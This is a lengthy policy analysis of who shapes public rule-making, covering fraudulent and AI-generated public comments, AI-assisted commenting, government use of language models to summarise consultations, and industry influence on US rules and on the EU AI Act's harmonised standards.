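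The industry group Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC, about 50 cents each. The companies it hired were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), they instead made up responses and attached real people's names without their consent. One company used personal details that had been stolen in a data breach and posted online.

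Fraudulent comments also supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old student used automated software to send 7.7 million of them under false names, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million. Slightly more of the fake comments supported net neutrality than opposed it.

The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the suppliers agreed to pay $4.4 million. Three others later paid $615,000, according to the office's *New York Attorney General James Secures $615,000 from Companies*.

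Senators had asked the FCC to delay its vote, but it repealed the rules on schedule in December 2017. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, defended the decision in letters to the senators the next month (FCC, 2018). He wrote that the agency didn't decide policy "merely by tallying the comments" and had never required commenters to prove their identity. It had not relied on or cited comments that took a side without giving reasons. When people complained that comments had been filed in their names, the FCC invited them to file a statement saying so.

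Pai's argument is reasonable as far as the law goes, since a fake letter without an argument can't mislead officials who ignore all such letters. But roughly four million comments were apparently genuine, and officials ignored those that simply said yes or no along with the fakes. The industry group clearly thought numbers mattered, since in internal documents it described its aim as giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

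Campaign groups worry that fraud will give agencies an excuse to discount comments from real people. In Free Press' *Pro-democracy groups and leaders urge federal agencies not to silence public*, they argued that agencies must not treat the public's comments like fraudulent ones. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, distinguished between the two in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). It recommended that agencies flag computer-generated comments that they can identify and let people remove or anonymise comments falsely filed in their names.

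### Comments written with AI

The fake net neutrality comments didn't require generative AI, but a language model can word the same request in 20,000 different ways, which makes the comments harder for software to group. Officials may then mistake one sponsor's opinion for thousands of separate ones.

The best-known suspected case comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers more than 17 million people, rejected two rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. It had received over 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments.

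A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He didn't answer questions about who had paid for it.

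The case is weak evidence about AI because, despite the headline, it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, according to the article. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI to write these messages, but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising them.

There is better evidence that some people never agreed to send anything. The district's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed their emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff also found an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

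Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, which voted 7–5. Klink also said they had made a massive difference, but he was promoting a service. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting to speak for or against the rules. The board's members are elected or appointed, and they probably pay more attention to numbers than an agency's lawyers do.

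In the San Francisco Bay Area, at least ten emails opposing air-quality rules were sent in people's names without their consent, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The sponsors had used another company that advertises AI. They say their campaign didn't use AI, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the Southern California rules, has 65 mass campaigns of its own in the Brookings data, though asking members to sign a letter is very different from signing it for them.

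Planning Magazine describes a more open use of AI in Britain, a service that takes a citizen's objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review. The objection is real, but the citizen may know nothing about most of the projects.

It is unclear how common AI-written comments are. According to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that campaigns on energy projects and green regulations often used automation and AI, and that some agencies were considering ways to screen such comments out. But the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran all the comments from two recent FCC proceedings through an AI detector and found very few written by AI. The Institute had an AI model write up the result, and one of the proceedings had only 61 comments.

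Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether rulemaking officials can tell AI-written comments from human ones. The Administrative Conference lists telling them apart as a problem agencies may face. A useful experiment would add comments of known origin to those in a real rulemaking, then check which ones staff flagged as AI-written and whether they answered those differently.

It doesn't always matter who wrote a comment. If a comment points out that a definition contradicts another law, officials can check this whoever wrote it. They can't so easily check a nurse's account of a diagnostic system that misread her patients' scans. If software invented the nurse, officials may treat a made-up incident as evidence.

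### Help for people without a lawyer

AI can also help real people say what they mean. In a survey experiment by Arsenault and Kreps, *The Role of Large Language Models in Public Commenting* (2026), participants drafted public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, and reviewers consistently rated the assisted comments higher.

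But the participants did not report understanding the policy any better, and education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. According to the abstract published by the Social Science Research Council, the improvement in quality didn't favour any educational group. Arsenault and Kreps still think the improvement could matter most to less-educated people, whose comments might now be good enough for policymakers to take seriously. That is plausible, but the experiment measured reviewers' ratings, not whether an agency changed a rule or even replied.

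In the earlier formula, AI lowers the cost of taking part (*C*). The small firm in the worked example could expect to gain €400 from a comment that cost €300 to write. A firm with half as much at stake would expect to gain only €200, so it would not comment. If AI halved the cost to €150, that firm would comment too. The citizen's expected gain was €0.0005, so even if AI cut her cost from €100 to €1, she would still spend 2,000 times her expected gain.

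AI should therefore help most where people have something to say but struggle to write it down. A school that has used a faulty grading tool could use AI to turn its experience into a comment on a particular clause, which would widen the range of views in a consultation. The school's knowledge of the tool is a kind of expertise that a model can't supply to a school that has never used one. Large companies have the same models, so the gap between their comments and everyone else's may not shrink.

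### Governments that use AI to read comments

If comments become easier to write, agencies will have more to read. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to analyse comments. It also cites former federal officials who warn that courts could overturn actions agencies take with such tools.

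*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that software could group comments by the issues they raise, and the agency could record how it dealt with each issue. The agency could also count form letters as a sign of public interest without treating them as independent technical evidence. Agencies already have to sort large piles of comments, so a documented method could improve on tired staff skimming them.

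Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, tried large-scale machine analysis in its October 2025 public consultation on a new national AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 participants and 64,600 responses to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six per participant. Geist's *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that the ministry used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to read the submissions and identify common themes.

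ISED said that human reviewers had "validated and refined" the analysis. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* points out that the AI system also wrote some of the report's text. Human review is useful, but it does not replace measuring how often the system makes errors.

The summary also gave little idea of how many people held each opinion. It said respondents had strongly emphasised the need for AI talent, but BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, objected in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that it wasn't clear who these respondents were or how many there were. BetaKit's own analysis, *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, found respondents divided between AI's economic promise and its risks.

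BetaKit could check the summary because ISED had published the raw responses. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa welcomes this openness and the ministry's explanation of how it used AI, though she notes that the summary didn't name the models. Few governments publish enough for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

Whether a small error rate is acceptable depends on what the government wants from the comments. If software misfiles one comment in a hundred at random, the ranking of the main themes will hardly change. But a misfiled comment might be the only one explaining that a proposed test doesn't work for people who use a wheelchair. A summary of common themes can leave out such a point even if the software files every comment correctly, because only one person made it.

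Repeating the analysis doesn't solve this, since a model can make the same mistake each time. In Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's study of the EU's consultation, five sets of scores were nearly identical but barely matched respondents' survey answers. An agency could instead plant a few dozen unusual objections among the comments and count how many reach the officials who write the rule. It could also have staff read a random sample in full. Without such checks, machine reading helps an agency handle large numbers of comments but may narrow the range of views it hears.

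### AI in committee work

Standards committees have far fewer comments to read than governments do, but their members have very little time. ISO and the IEC have issued guidance on how members may use AI, and ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) summarises the second version. The guidance sets out acceptable uses for individual tools, tools that national members license, and tools that ISO and the IEC license. It also covers the responsibilities of committee officers and experts, confidentiality, intellectual property and data protection.

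Confidentiality is probably one reason for separating the tools by who provides them. An expert who pastes an unpublished draft into her personal chatbot account may be sending it to an outside company. The standards body can license a tool on terms that prevent the company from keeping or reusing the text. It could also give a charity's expert the same software as her colleague from Microsoft, at no cost to the charity.

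AI tools could save a part-time representative a lot of reading. The group writing JTC 21's risk-management standard had more than 400 requests to review. Software could pick out the ones that affect workers' rights, perhaps twenty of them, and explain the jargon. A trade unionist with ten hours a month could then spend that time arguing about those requests. She would still have to attend the meetings and persuade the other experts, and somebody would have to check that the software hadn't missed any relevant requests.

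## Do the rules change depending on who takes part?

Companies take part in most rule-making more than anyone else, but that doesn't prove the rules suit them. Finding out requires comparing what each side asked for with what the rule-makers then did. Political scientists have done this for a few hundred American rules and European laws. Nobody outside JTC 21 can do it properly for the AI Act's standards, because the working drafts are confidential, but some evidence has come out through official letters, newsletters and votes.

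### What American agencies do with comments

The best-known test is *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. They collected almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules that US agencies worked on between 1994 and 2001. The rules covered subjects such as workplace and transport safety, and few people outside the affected industries would have heard of them. Businesses and their associations sent about 57% of the comments, and public interest groups about 6%.

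Yackee and Yackee noted whether each commenter wanted more regulation than the agency had proposed, or less. They then compared the proposal with the final rule to see which way the agency had moved. Agencies tended to move in the direction businesses had asked for, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. The researchers found no similar movement towards other groups.

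Thirty-odd rules is a small sample, and the method places every rule on a single scale from less regulation to more. A company's request for a different laboratory test, rather than a weaker limit, hardly fits on that scale. The result also doesn't show whether businesses win because they are businesses or because so few people argue with them. In *Interest Group Competition on Federal Agency Rules*, Amy McKay and Susan Webb Yackee (2007) found that agencies tended to favour whichever side sent more comments. If that is the explanation, a few more opponents could make a real difference to an obscure rule on which only one side usually comments.

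In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters counted the meetings, calls and letters in the EPA's public files on 90 rules limiting toxic air pollution from particular industries. Before the EPA published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 such contacts with the agency per rule, while public interest groups had an average of 0.7.

The gap between industry and public interest groups was smaller after the EPA published its proposed rules, but industry still sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups sent 4%. About half of the rules received no comments from public interest groups. The EPA then revised its proposals, and more than four-fifths of the significant changes weakened the rule.

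Some of the early contacts were unavoidable. Congress had told the EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved, and the agency had to get many of the emissions figures from the plants. A company that answers questions about its emissions isn't lobbying in the ordinary sense, though it can choose what else to include in its reply. On the other hand, the files omit conversations that nobody wrote down.

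### Why influence is hard to prove

Suppose an agency proposes to limit a pollutant to one part per million, and a manufacturer shows that no available instrument can measure less than two. The agency raises the limit to two. This only corrects a mistake, but a researcher would record it as a weaker rule and a win for business. Companies notice many such mistakes because they run the machines. Their comments also tend to contain more evidence, as Krawiec found with the Volcker rule. An agency that may have to defend itself in court has good reason to take a detailed objection seriously.

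The outcome can still be unfair. The same proposal might overlook the workers who clean the machines and breathe in far more of the pollutant than anyone else, and their union might be unable to pay somebody to read the draft and point this out. An agency can be honest, accept only good arguments and still write rules that favour business, because it mostly hears about the mistakes that cost companies money.

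Ideally, a researcher would compare business comments with equally good comments from other groups, but that is difficult when the other groups send so few. For example, the EPA figures that Prasad reported compare long comments from organisations with short campaign letters, so they can't show how the EPA would have treated a campaigner who wrote like a company lawyer.

Another difficulty is that agencies can guess what the comments will say. *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (Brian Libgober, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which an agency chooses its proposal knowing who is likely to object, and groups comment only if the proposal gives them enough reason to. The changes between the proposal and the final rule are then a poor guide to whom the agency favours.

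An example with invented numbers shows why. Three agencies each write a rule whose strictness can be anywhere from 0 to 10, and industry wants a 4.

| Agency | Strictness it wants at first | Proposal | Final rule | Who seems to have won? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with industry from the start | 4 | 4 | 4 | Nobody |
| Wants a strict rule but learns from comments | 8 | 8 | 7 | Industry |
| Wants a fairly strict rule and leaves itself room to give way | 7 | 9 | 7 | Industry |

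A researcher who compared proposals with final rules would find a business bias in the second and third agencies, which both ended up with strict rules. The first agency would look neutral even though it gave industry exactly what it wanted, because industry had nothing left to ask for.

Yackee and Yackee's result could therefore overstate the influence of business if agencies routinely propose more than they want, or understate it if companies settle the main points before the proposal comes out. The companies in Wagner's study had many chances to do so, with 84 contacts per rule. William West examined 42 rules in *Formal Procedures, Informal Processes, Accountability, and Responsiveness in Bureaucratic Policy Making* (2004) and found that public comments seldom led to important changes, as one would expect if agencies make most of their decisions earlier.

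### Studies that find little bias

Golden, who counted the comments on eleven American rules, also checked what the agencies did with them. She found no undue business influence, even though businesses sent most of the comments that two of the three agencies received. When the agencies did listen, they listened mainly to commenters who supported their existing plans.

Research on the EU suggests something similar. In *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), Heike Klüver compared the positions of 2,696 interest groups with the outcomes of 56 policy debates. Business groups were not systematically more successful than others. Groups did better when their side as a whole could offer more information, economic weight and support from citizens. Economic weight still helps companies, but it also helps a charity on the same side as a large industry.

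In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall examined 70 proposed European laws and the positions of more than 1,000 organisations. They found that business did worse than citizen groups. Many of the proposals added regulation, which the Commission and the Parliament generally wanted, so businesses were often defending the existing rules against both institutions.

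These findings conflict less with the American ones than they seem to. The two European studies cover proposals for laws, which elected politicians debate and newspapers report. Yackee and Yackee studied obscure rules, where Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict that business does well. The rules Golden studied were also little known, so the pattern isn't perfect. But an AI standard is much more like a rule on railway brakes than a law that the European Parliament debates for two years, so the American results are the more worrying precedent.

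### Did the comments shape the AI Action Plan?

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, four months after it stopped taking comments. Carvão and colleagues had finished their study of the comments a month earlier, so the plan can't have influenced their account of what commenters wanted. They used a language model to label all the submissions, and they read 45 closely, including those from all 16 companies they classed as Big Tech.

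Companies agreed that the United States should lead in AI, but disagreed on how. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mostly wanted speed. Microsoft and IBM put more weight on voluntary safeguards, which they thought would make customers trust AI enough to buy it. Venture capital firms wanted the least regulation of all. Anthropic was unusual in asking for compulsory tests. Civil rights groups wanted legal duties that few companies mentioned. The table compares some of these requests with the finished plan.

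| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules that override state AI laws | Google, Meta, OpenAI and venture capital firms | Discouraged federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules, but did not override their laws |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | Amazon | Agreed |
| Support for open models | Meta, IBM and Cloudflare | Agreed |
| A centre for sharing information about AI security threats | True Ventures, a venture capital firm | Agreed |
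| Limits on developers' liability | True Ventures | Left out |
| Compulsory tests if models pose critical national security risks | Anthropic | Proposed government testing in partnership with developers, without a duty to take part |
| Legally enforceable bias audits | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Left out |
| Public comment before the government buys AI tools | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group | Left out |

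Companies got more of what they asked for than civil rights groups did. But in January 2025, before it asked for comments, the administration had promised to remove barriers to AI, so it might have written much the same plan without reading the comments.

The evidence of influence would be stronger for an idea that the administration had never mentioned and that only one kind of respondent proposed. The centre for sharing information about threats comes closest. Carvão and colleagues say that proposing it set venture capital firms like True Ventures apart, but they compared only a small selection of responses. American banks and electricity companies have also had similar centres for more than twenty years, so officials could easily have thought of the idea themselves.

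Companies also failed to get some things that mattered greatly to them. The plan does not mention copyright, although Google and OpenAI had asked for permission to train models on copyrighted works. Nearly all the individuals who commented also wrote about copyright, in thousands of letters that usually took the opposite side. At the launch, President Trump said that AI developers couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book they learn from, but the plan left the matter to the courts.

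The companies' comments and the White House plan are most alike in how they define safety. Carvão and colleagues found that companies treated safety mainly as a technical property, to be achieved through secure development and common standards. Civil society groups also included fairness, public oversight and remedies for people harmed by AI systems. Companies seldom mentioned discrimination. In the plan, the White House proposed research into how models work and how to control them, and tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but nothing to help job applicants rejected by biased tools.

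That could be the companies' influence, but the administration had its own reasons. It used the plan to tell NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The plan is consistent with both explanations, so reading it can't show which is right. Dated earlier drafts or interviews with the officials who wrote the plan might show that.

### Weaker standards?

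Uneven participation could make the requirements in the AI Act's standards weaker or vaguer, leave out subjects, or delay the texts, among other possible effects. The standards are certainly late, and there is some official evidence that drafts were too vague, but the causes of both are uncertain. The claim that participation has weakened the standards or kept subjects out of them is still mostly conjecture.

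A weaker standard might have come from the definition of "risk". In ISO's management standards, risk is broadly the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, on an organisation's goals. In the AI Act, it is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects many applicants over 50. A company using the ISO definition might rank this as a small risk if it expected to lose no customers and face no lawsuits. Under the AI Act's definition, it has to consider the harm to the applicants.

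This contrast is simplified, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect people and society. But the European Commission considered the differences "foundational" when it ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system.

The ruling shows that an international committee with very few consumer or worker representatives can agree on a text that doesn't do what European lawmakers wanted. If the Commission had accepted that text, ISO/IEC 42001, to save time, companies could have used it to claim compliance. But the ruling doesn't show that companies had weakened the standard, and the Commission didn't call it weak. SC 42 published it in 2023, before the Act became law, and wrote it for organisations worldwide, most of which will never have to comply with Article 17.

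The standard may still become a European one. According to ETUC, CEN and CENELEC held a public enquiry on adopting it directly, which ended on 12 February 2026. They did not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the Act. If they adopt it, a company could hold a certificate for a European standard on managing AI and still lack the presumption of conformity, which only EN 18286 gives for this requirement. Small companies without a lawyer could easily confuse the two.

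The working group unanimously approved prEN 18286, the first draft of EN 18286, but the national standards bodies stopped it in January 2026. Too few bodies were in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments.

ETUC does not say which countries voted against the draft or why, so the vote can't be treated as a victory for one side. Some may have thought the draft too weak for the people AI systems affect, and others may have thought it too expensive for companies or unclear. The number of comments doesn't help much either, since it includes corrections to commas as well as objections to whole clauses, and one organisation can send dozens.

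The project's editor prepared an answer to every comment, and the group set aside five days in London in March for requests to reconsider those answers. If the group had discussed all 1,288 comments in five eight-hour days, each would have had less than two minutes, so most of the editor's answers had to stand unless somebody challenged them. Commenters with no one in the group to challenge an answer for them depended heavily on the editor's judgement.

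The revised text passed its Formal Vote in June, less than five months after the enquiry closed, and the Commission cited it in October. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer organisation ANEC with working on the standard from the beginning and arguing for clear requirements that would strengthen consumer protection. A researcher could now try to find out whether ANEC got those requirements by comparing the enquiry draft with the published standard clause by clause, since both are available outside the committee. To connect the changes to the people who asked for them, the researcher would also need the table of comments, which the European Ombudsman's suggestions don't oblige anyone to release.

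Meanwhile, lawmakers eased the same duty in public. The Act originally let only the smallest firms set up a simplified quality management system. In July 2026, the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), provided for extending this option to all small and medium-sized companies. It also softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. But it strengthened the Act too, by adding a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. People who disagree with these choices can find out who proposed them and how their representatives voted.

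### Vaguer requirements

A dozen officials reviewed all the available draft standards in February 2025. The main problems they found were how the standards fitted together, what each covered, and "the level of granularity of technical requirements". The European Commission does not say whether the drafts were too general or too detailed. Too general is more likely, because the officials' checklist asks for clear wording and reproducible tests, and too much detail rarely interferes with either.

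The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. In an invented example, a company could satisfy the clause "The provider shall use qualified testers" with a hiring tool that works badly. A clause such as "The provider shall report the error rate for each age group, measured on at least 1,000 applications" would give an inspector something to check. A committee that can't agree on the second clause may well settle for something like the first.

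A committee might do that for several reasons. Companies may want to keep their freedom, or too few members may know how to write a good test. Researchers may not have worked out how to measure the problem. Members who disagree about fairness may choose general words because each can interpret them differently. The first two explanations concern who takes part, but the other two would apply even to a balanced committee. The Commission has published nothing that would let outsiders choose between them.

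Not every company benefits from vague standards, either. A large developer with good lawyers may like a flexible clause, but a small firm would often rather have a list of tests to pass. The main benefit of the presumption of conformity is legal certainty, and a vague standard provides less of it. So quite a few companies may have agreed with ANEC when it asked for clear requirements.

The Commission has responded by checking drafts earlier. It also asked its own researchers to explain what it needed. The JRC's October 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, discusses the main characteristics expected of the standards. By February 2026, ETUC was reporting that the drafts on risk management and on logging, transparency and human oversight had gone to the Commission before their public enquiries. The committee had also written a technical report on how the standards fit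 together, an area officials had identified as a weakness a year before.

These checks probably make the standards more precise, but they also mean the Commission and the drafters settle many points before outsiders see a text, much as the EPA and industry did in Wagner's study. The Commission has a better claim to speak for the public than a chemical company. Still, anyone who reads only the enquiry draft and the final standard will miss what changed at this earlier stage.

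The Commission accepted that at least one standard was good enough when it cited EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard provides a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It was perhaps the easiest standard to make precise, because an inspector can check whether a company has a procedure for handling complaints without deciding how many wrongful rejections are too many.

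The harder questions concern the standards that are still unfinished. The risk-management draft, for example, contains methods for deciding whether a company's safeguards reduce risk to an acceptable level, but even a very detailed method can leave the company to decide what is acceptable. JTC 21's draft on bias likewise lets the provider choose and justify its own measure of fairness. A standard that has to cover both exam marking and border control cannot avoid allowing some of that freedom, but the rules may therefore remain vague where it matters most to the people the systems assess.

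### Missing subjects

A missing clause is harder to notice than a bad one, and energy use looks like a good example. The AI Act requires the European Commission to request standardisation work on reducing the energy and other resources that AI systems consume. But the Commission describes its 2025 request as covering Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, none of which is about energy. ECOS, the environmental organisation, is also the least active of the four Annex III organisations in JTC 21.

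Energy is probably not missing because the environmental seat is nearly empty. The Commission had already chosen the subjects of the request, so even a very active expert from ECOS could not have added energy to it from inside a working group. ECOS may have stayed in the background because the request contained so little for it to work on. Its best chance to influence the list was the consultation before the request.

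The draft on bias has a narrower gap, because it covers only bias that neither the provider nor the company using the system intended. That limit is defensible, since a standard for honest companies is unlikely to stop a dishonest one, and deliberate discrimination is illegal anyway. But a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether bias was deliberate, and an inspector may not be able to either. Equinet may well have raised this problem in JTC 21, and the committee may have had a good answer, which the minutes would show.

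The drafts include other subjects that civil society cares about. The risk-management draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and it explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people. This doesn't prove that civil society put these subjects there, because the Act itself requires providers to consider fundamental rights and vulnerable people.

A researcher could look for missing subjects with fairly little effort. They could ask people who deal with complaints about AI, such as union officials and staff at equality bodies, to list the problems they see most often, before showing them the draft so that it doesn't influence their answers. The researcher could then check how many of these problems the draft covers, and whether the gaps are larger on subjects where nobody from the affected group took part. Until somebody does this, claims about missing subjects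 rest on a few examples that could be explained equally well in other ways.

### Delay

The standards are late, and lawmakers have acknowledged that this affected the law. But in the 2026 amendment, the European Union also blamed a delay in setting up national authorities and the system for checking high-risk AI, and JTC 21 had little to do with that delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the high-risk requirements applied.

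High-risk systems sold on their own, such as hiring tools, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than under the original Act. Systems inside regulated products, such as lifts, have until 2 August 2028, a year longer. When the European Parliamentary Research Service last updated its timeline, on 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the rest were in development.

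It is much less clear that low participation caused this, because the committee would probably have missed the deadline even with every seat full. The Commission's first deadline gave it 23 months, less than the two to five years that Galvagna gives for a typical standard. EN 18286 took about 41 months from the first request to its citation, which is within that range. For about the first year, the Act was not yet law, and the drafters had to work from a text that was still changing.

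Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, and if they were right, a few more people who could write tests would have helped. But adding participants can slow a committee down. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its work slowed considerably between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts between participants with commercial interests at stake. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that newcomers caused delays by reopening questions that the others had almost settled.

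Many companies wanted more time anyway. In July 2025, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The late standards gave lawmakers a practical reason to agree to a similar delay. Nobody has shown that any company slowed JTC 21's work on purpose, and companies that had already prepared for the Act had good reason to want the standards finished.

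The attempt to catch up has also made it harder for some people to take part. By November 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* described the standards as "long-overdue", and the working groups were moving quickly. On the draft about logging, transparency and human oversight, experts had until 4 January 2026 to ask for changes to the editor's answers, and the group began its review three days later. On the draft about accuracy and robustness, the deadline was 27 January and the review started the next day. Someone who works on standards full time can read the other members' requests in an evening and arrive with a reply, but a part-time representative would probably first see them in the meeting.

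## What has been tried to widen participation, and has it worked?

Governments and standards bodies have tried several ways to bring in more people. Some publish members' names or limit how many seats one interest can hold. Others train newcomers, release early drafts, choose citizens by lot or have officials write the rules. Few people have measured the results, so much of the evidence comes from single cases, some of them outside AI.

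### Publishing names and minutes

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those the European Commission set for its expert groups in 2016. The closest American equivalent is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires most groups of outsiders that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings and normally to hold them in public.

| | Commission expert groups | US federal advisory committees | JTC 21 |
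|---|---|---|---|
| Members' names | Public register | Public database | Participants only |
| Employer or interest represented | Public | Usually public | Missing from the central register |
| Agendas and minutes | Public, with exceptions | Public, with exceptions | Participants only |
| Balance | Commission aims for it as far as possible | Law requires "fairly balanced" points of view | Standards bodies must encourage participation |

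The US Federal Advisory Committee Act has opened one important AI body to the public. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired its 15 members, who included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It mostly worked in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it. In June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Act applied, and the commission then held public meetings and released documents. The ruling didn't change who the members were, and there is no good evidence that it changed their recommendations. The Act also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced", but American courts disagree about whether they can judge what that means, which makes the requirement hard to enforce.

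The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines in 2019, had 52 members, and anyone could look up who they were in a few minutes. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained publicly that the group had only four ethicists and that industry was too strong. Outsiders could check his count, but that didn't give ethicists any more seats. Corporate Europe Observatory had to search LinkedIn to make a similar count for JTC 21.

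Google and IBM also had people in that expert group, which weakens the European Commission's argument that its conflict-of-interest rule would shut AI companies out of JTC 21. Under the 2016 decision, people appointed in a personal capacity must declare their interests, while a company can join as an organisation if it signs the EU's lobbying register. CEN and CENELEC could copy that arrangement without losing any engineers.

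Publishing minutes is riskier than publishing participants' employers, because people may speak less frankly. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, compared meetings of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee before and after it agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts. After the change, newer members prepared more thoroughly but were also more inclined to go along with the others. The researchers thought the first effect was stronger. An engineer whose employer reads the minutes may find it harder to compromise than a central banker does, so a standards committee might do better to publish its decisions and reasons without naming who said what.

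### Limiting one group's share

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the private bodies that write American national standards. Its rulebook, the *Essential Requirements*, says that no single interest category, person or organisation may dominate the process. Dominance means using superior strength or representation to deny other views a fair hearing.

Each body sorts its voting members into categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. Under the usual rule, no category may make up more than a third of a committee that writes a safety standard, or a majority of any other committee.

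A committee that fails this test doesn't have to stop work, but the standards body must look for members from the missing categories. ANSI also audits the bodies it accredits, hears appeals and can withdraw accreditation. But nobody has to test for dominance unless someone affected by the standard complains in writing, so the rule works best for people who already follow the committee closely enough to notice a problem.

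Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 company representatives among JTC 21's 143 known members, or 38%. If companies were a single category, they would exceed ANSI's one-third limit for a safety standard even without the consultants, and the committee would need 19 more members from elsewhere to meet it. But ANSI would probably split companies between categories, since a firm that sells hiring software is a producer and a bank that buys it is a user. JTC 21 might therefore pass the test without recruiting anyone. Consultants could be hard to place in any category.

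A European version would also have to cover the national committees, since they decide how each country votes. An American case shows what can happen when the balance rule doesn't cover the final decision. In 1980 a panel of the National Fire Protection Association backed a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its model electrical code. The association's members then had to approve the change at their annual meeting, and almost anyone could join by paying a fee.

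Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people, paid for them to join and attend, and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's governing council decided that they had got round the rules without breaking them. A maker of plastic conduit had to sue under competition law, and won in the Supreme Court eight years after the vote, in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*.

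A committee with a strict limit can also lose expertise, because it has to turn experts away or wait for other people to join. JTC 21's group on data sets was asking for more contributions in December 2025. Excluding some of its engineers would have improved the ratio but made the draft worse.

### Newsletters and training

JTC 21 has relied mainly on encouragement. The Commission's request for AI standards requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part. The committee's inclusiveness task group has run a newsletter since January 2024. According to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, the newsletter had more than 100 subscribers that July, and by early 2026 it had about 500.

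The clearest measured change is in the newsletter's readership rather than in participation. Attendance is harder to judge. ETUC reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025, but this doesn't show whether the mix of interests had changed. The growth in liaison organisations since 2023 may be due more to the AI Act than to the newsletter.

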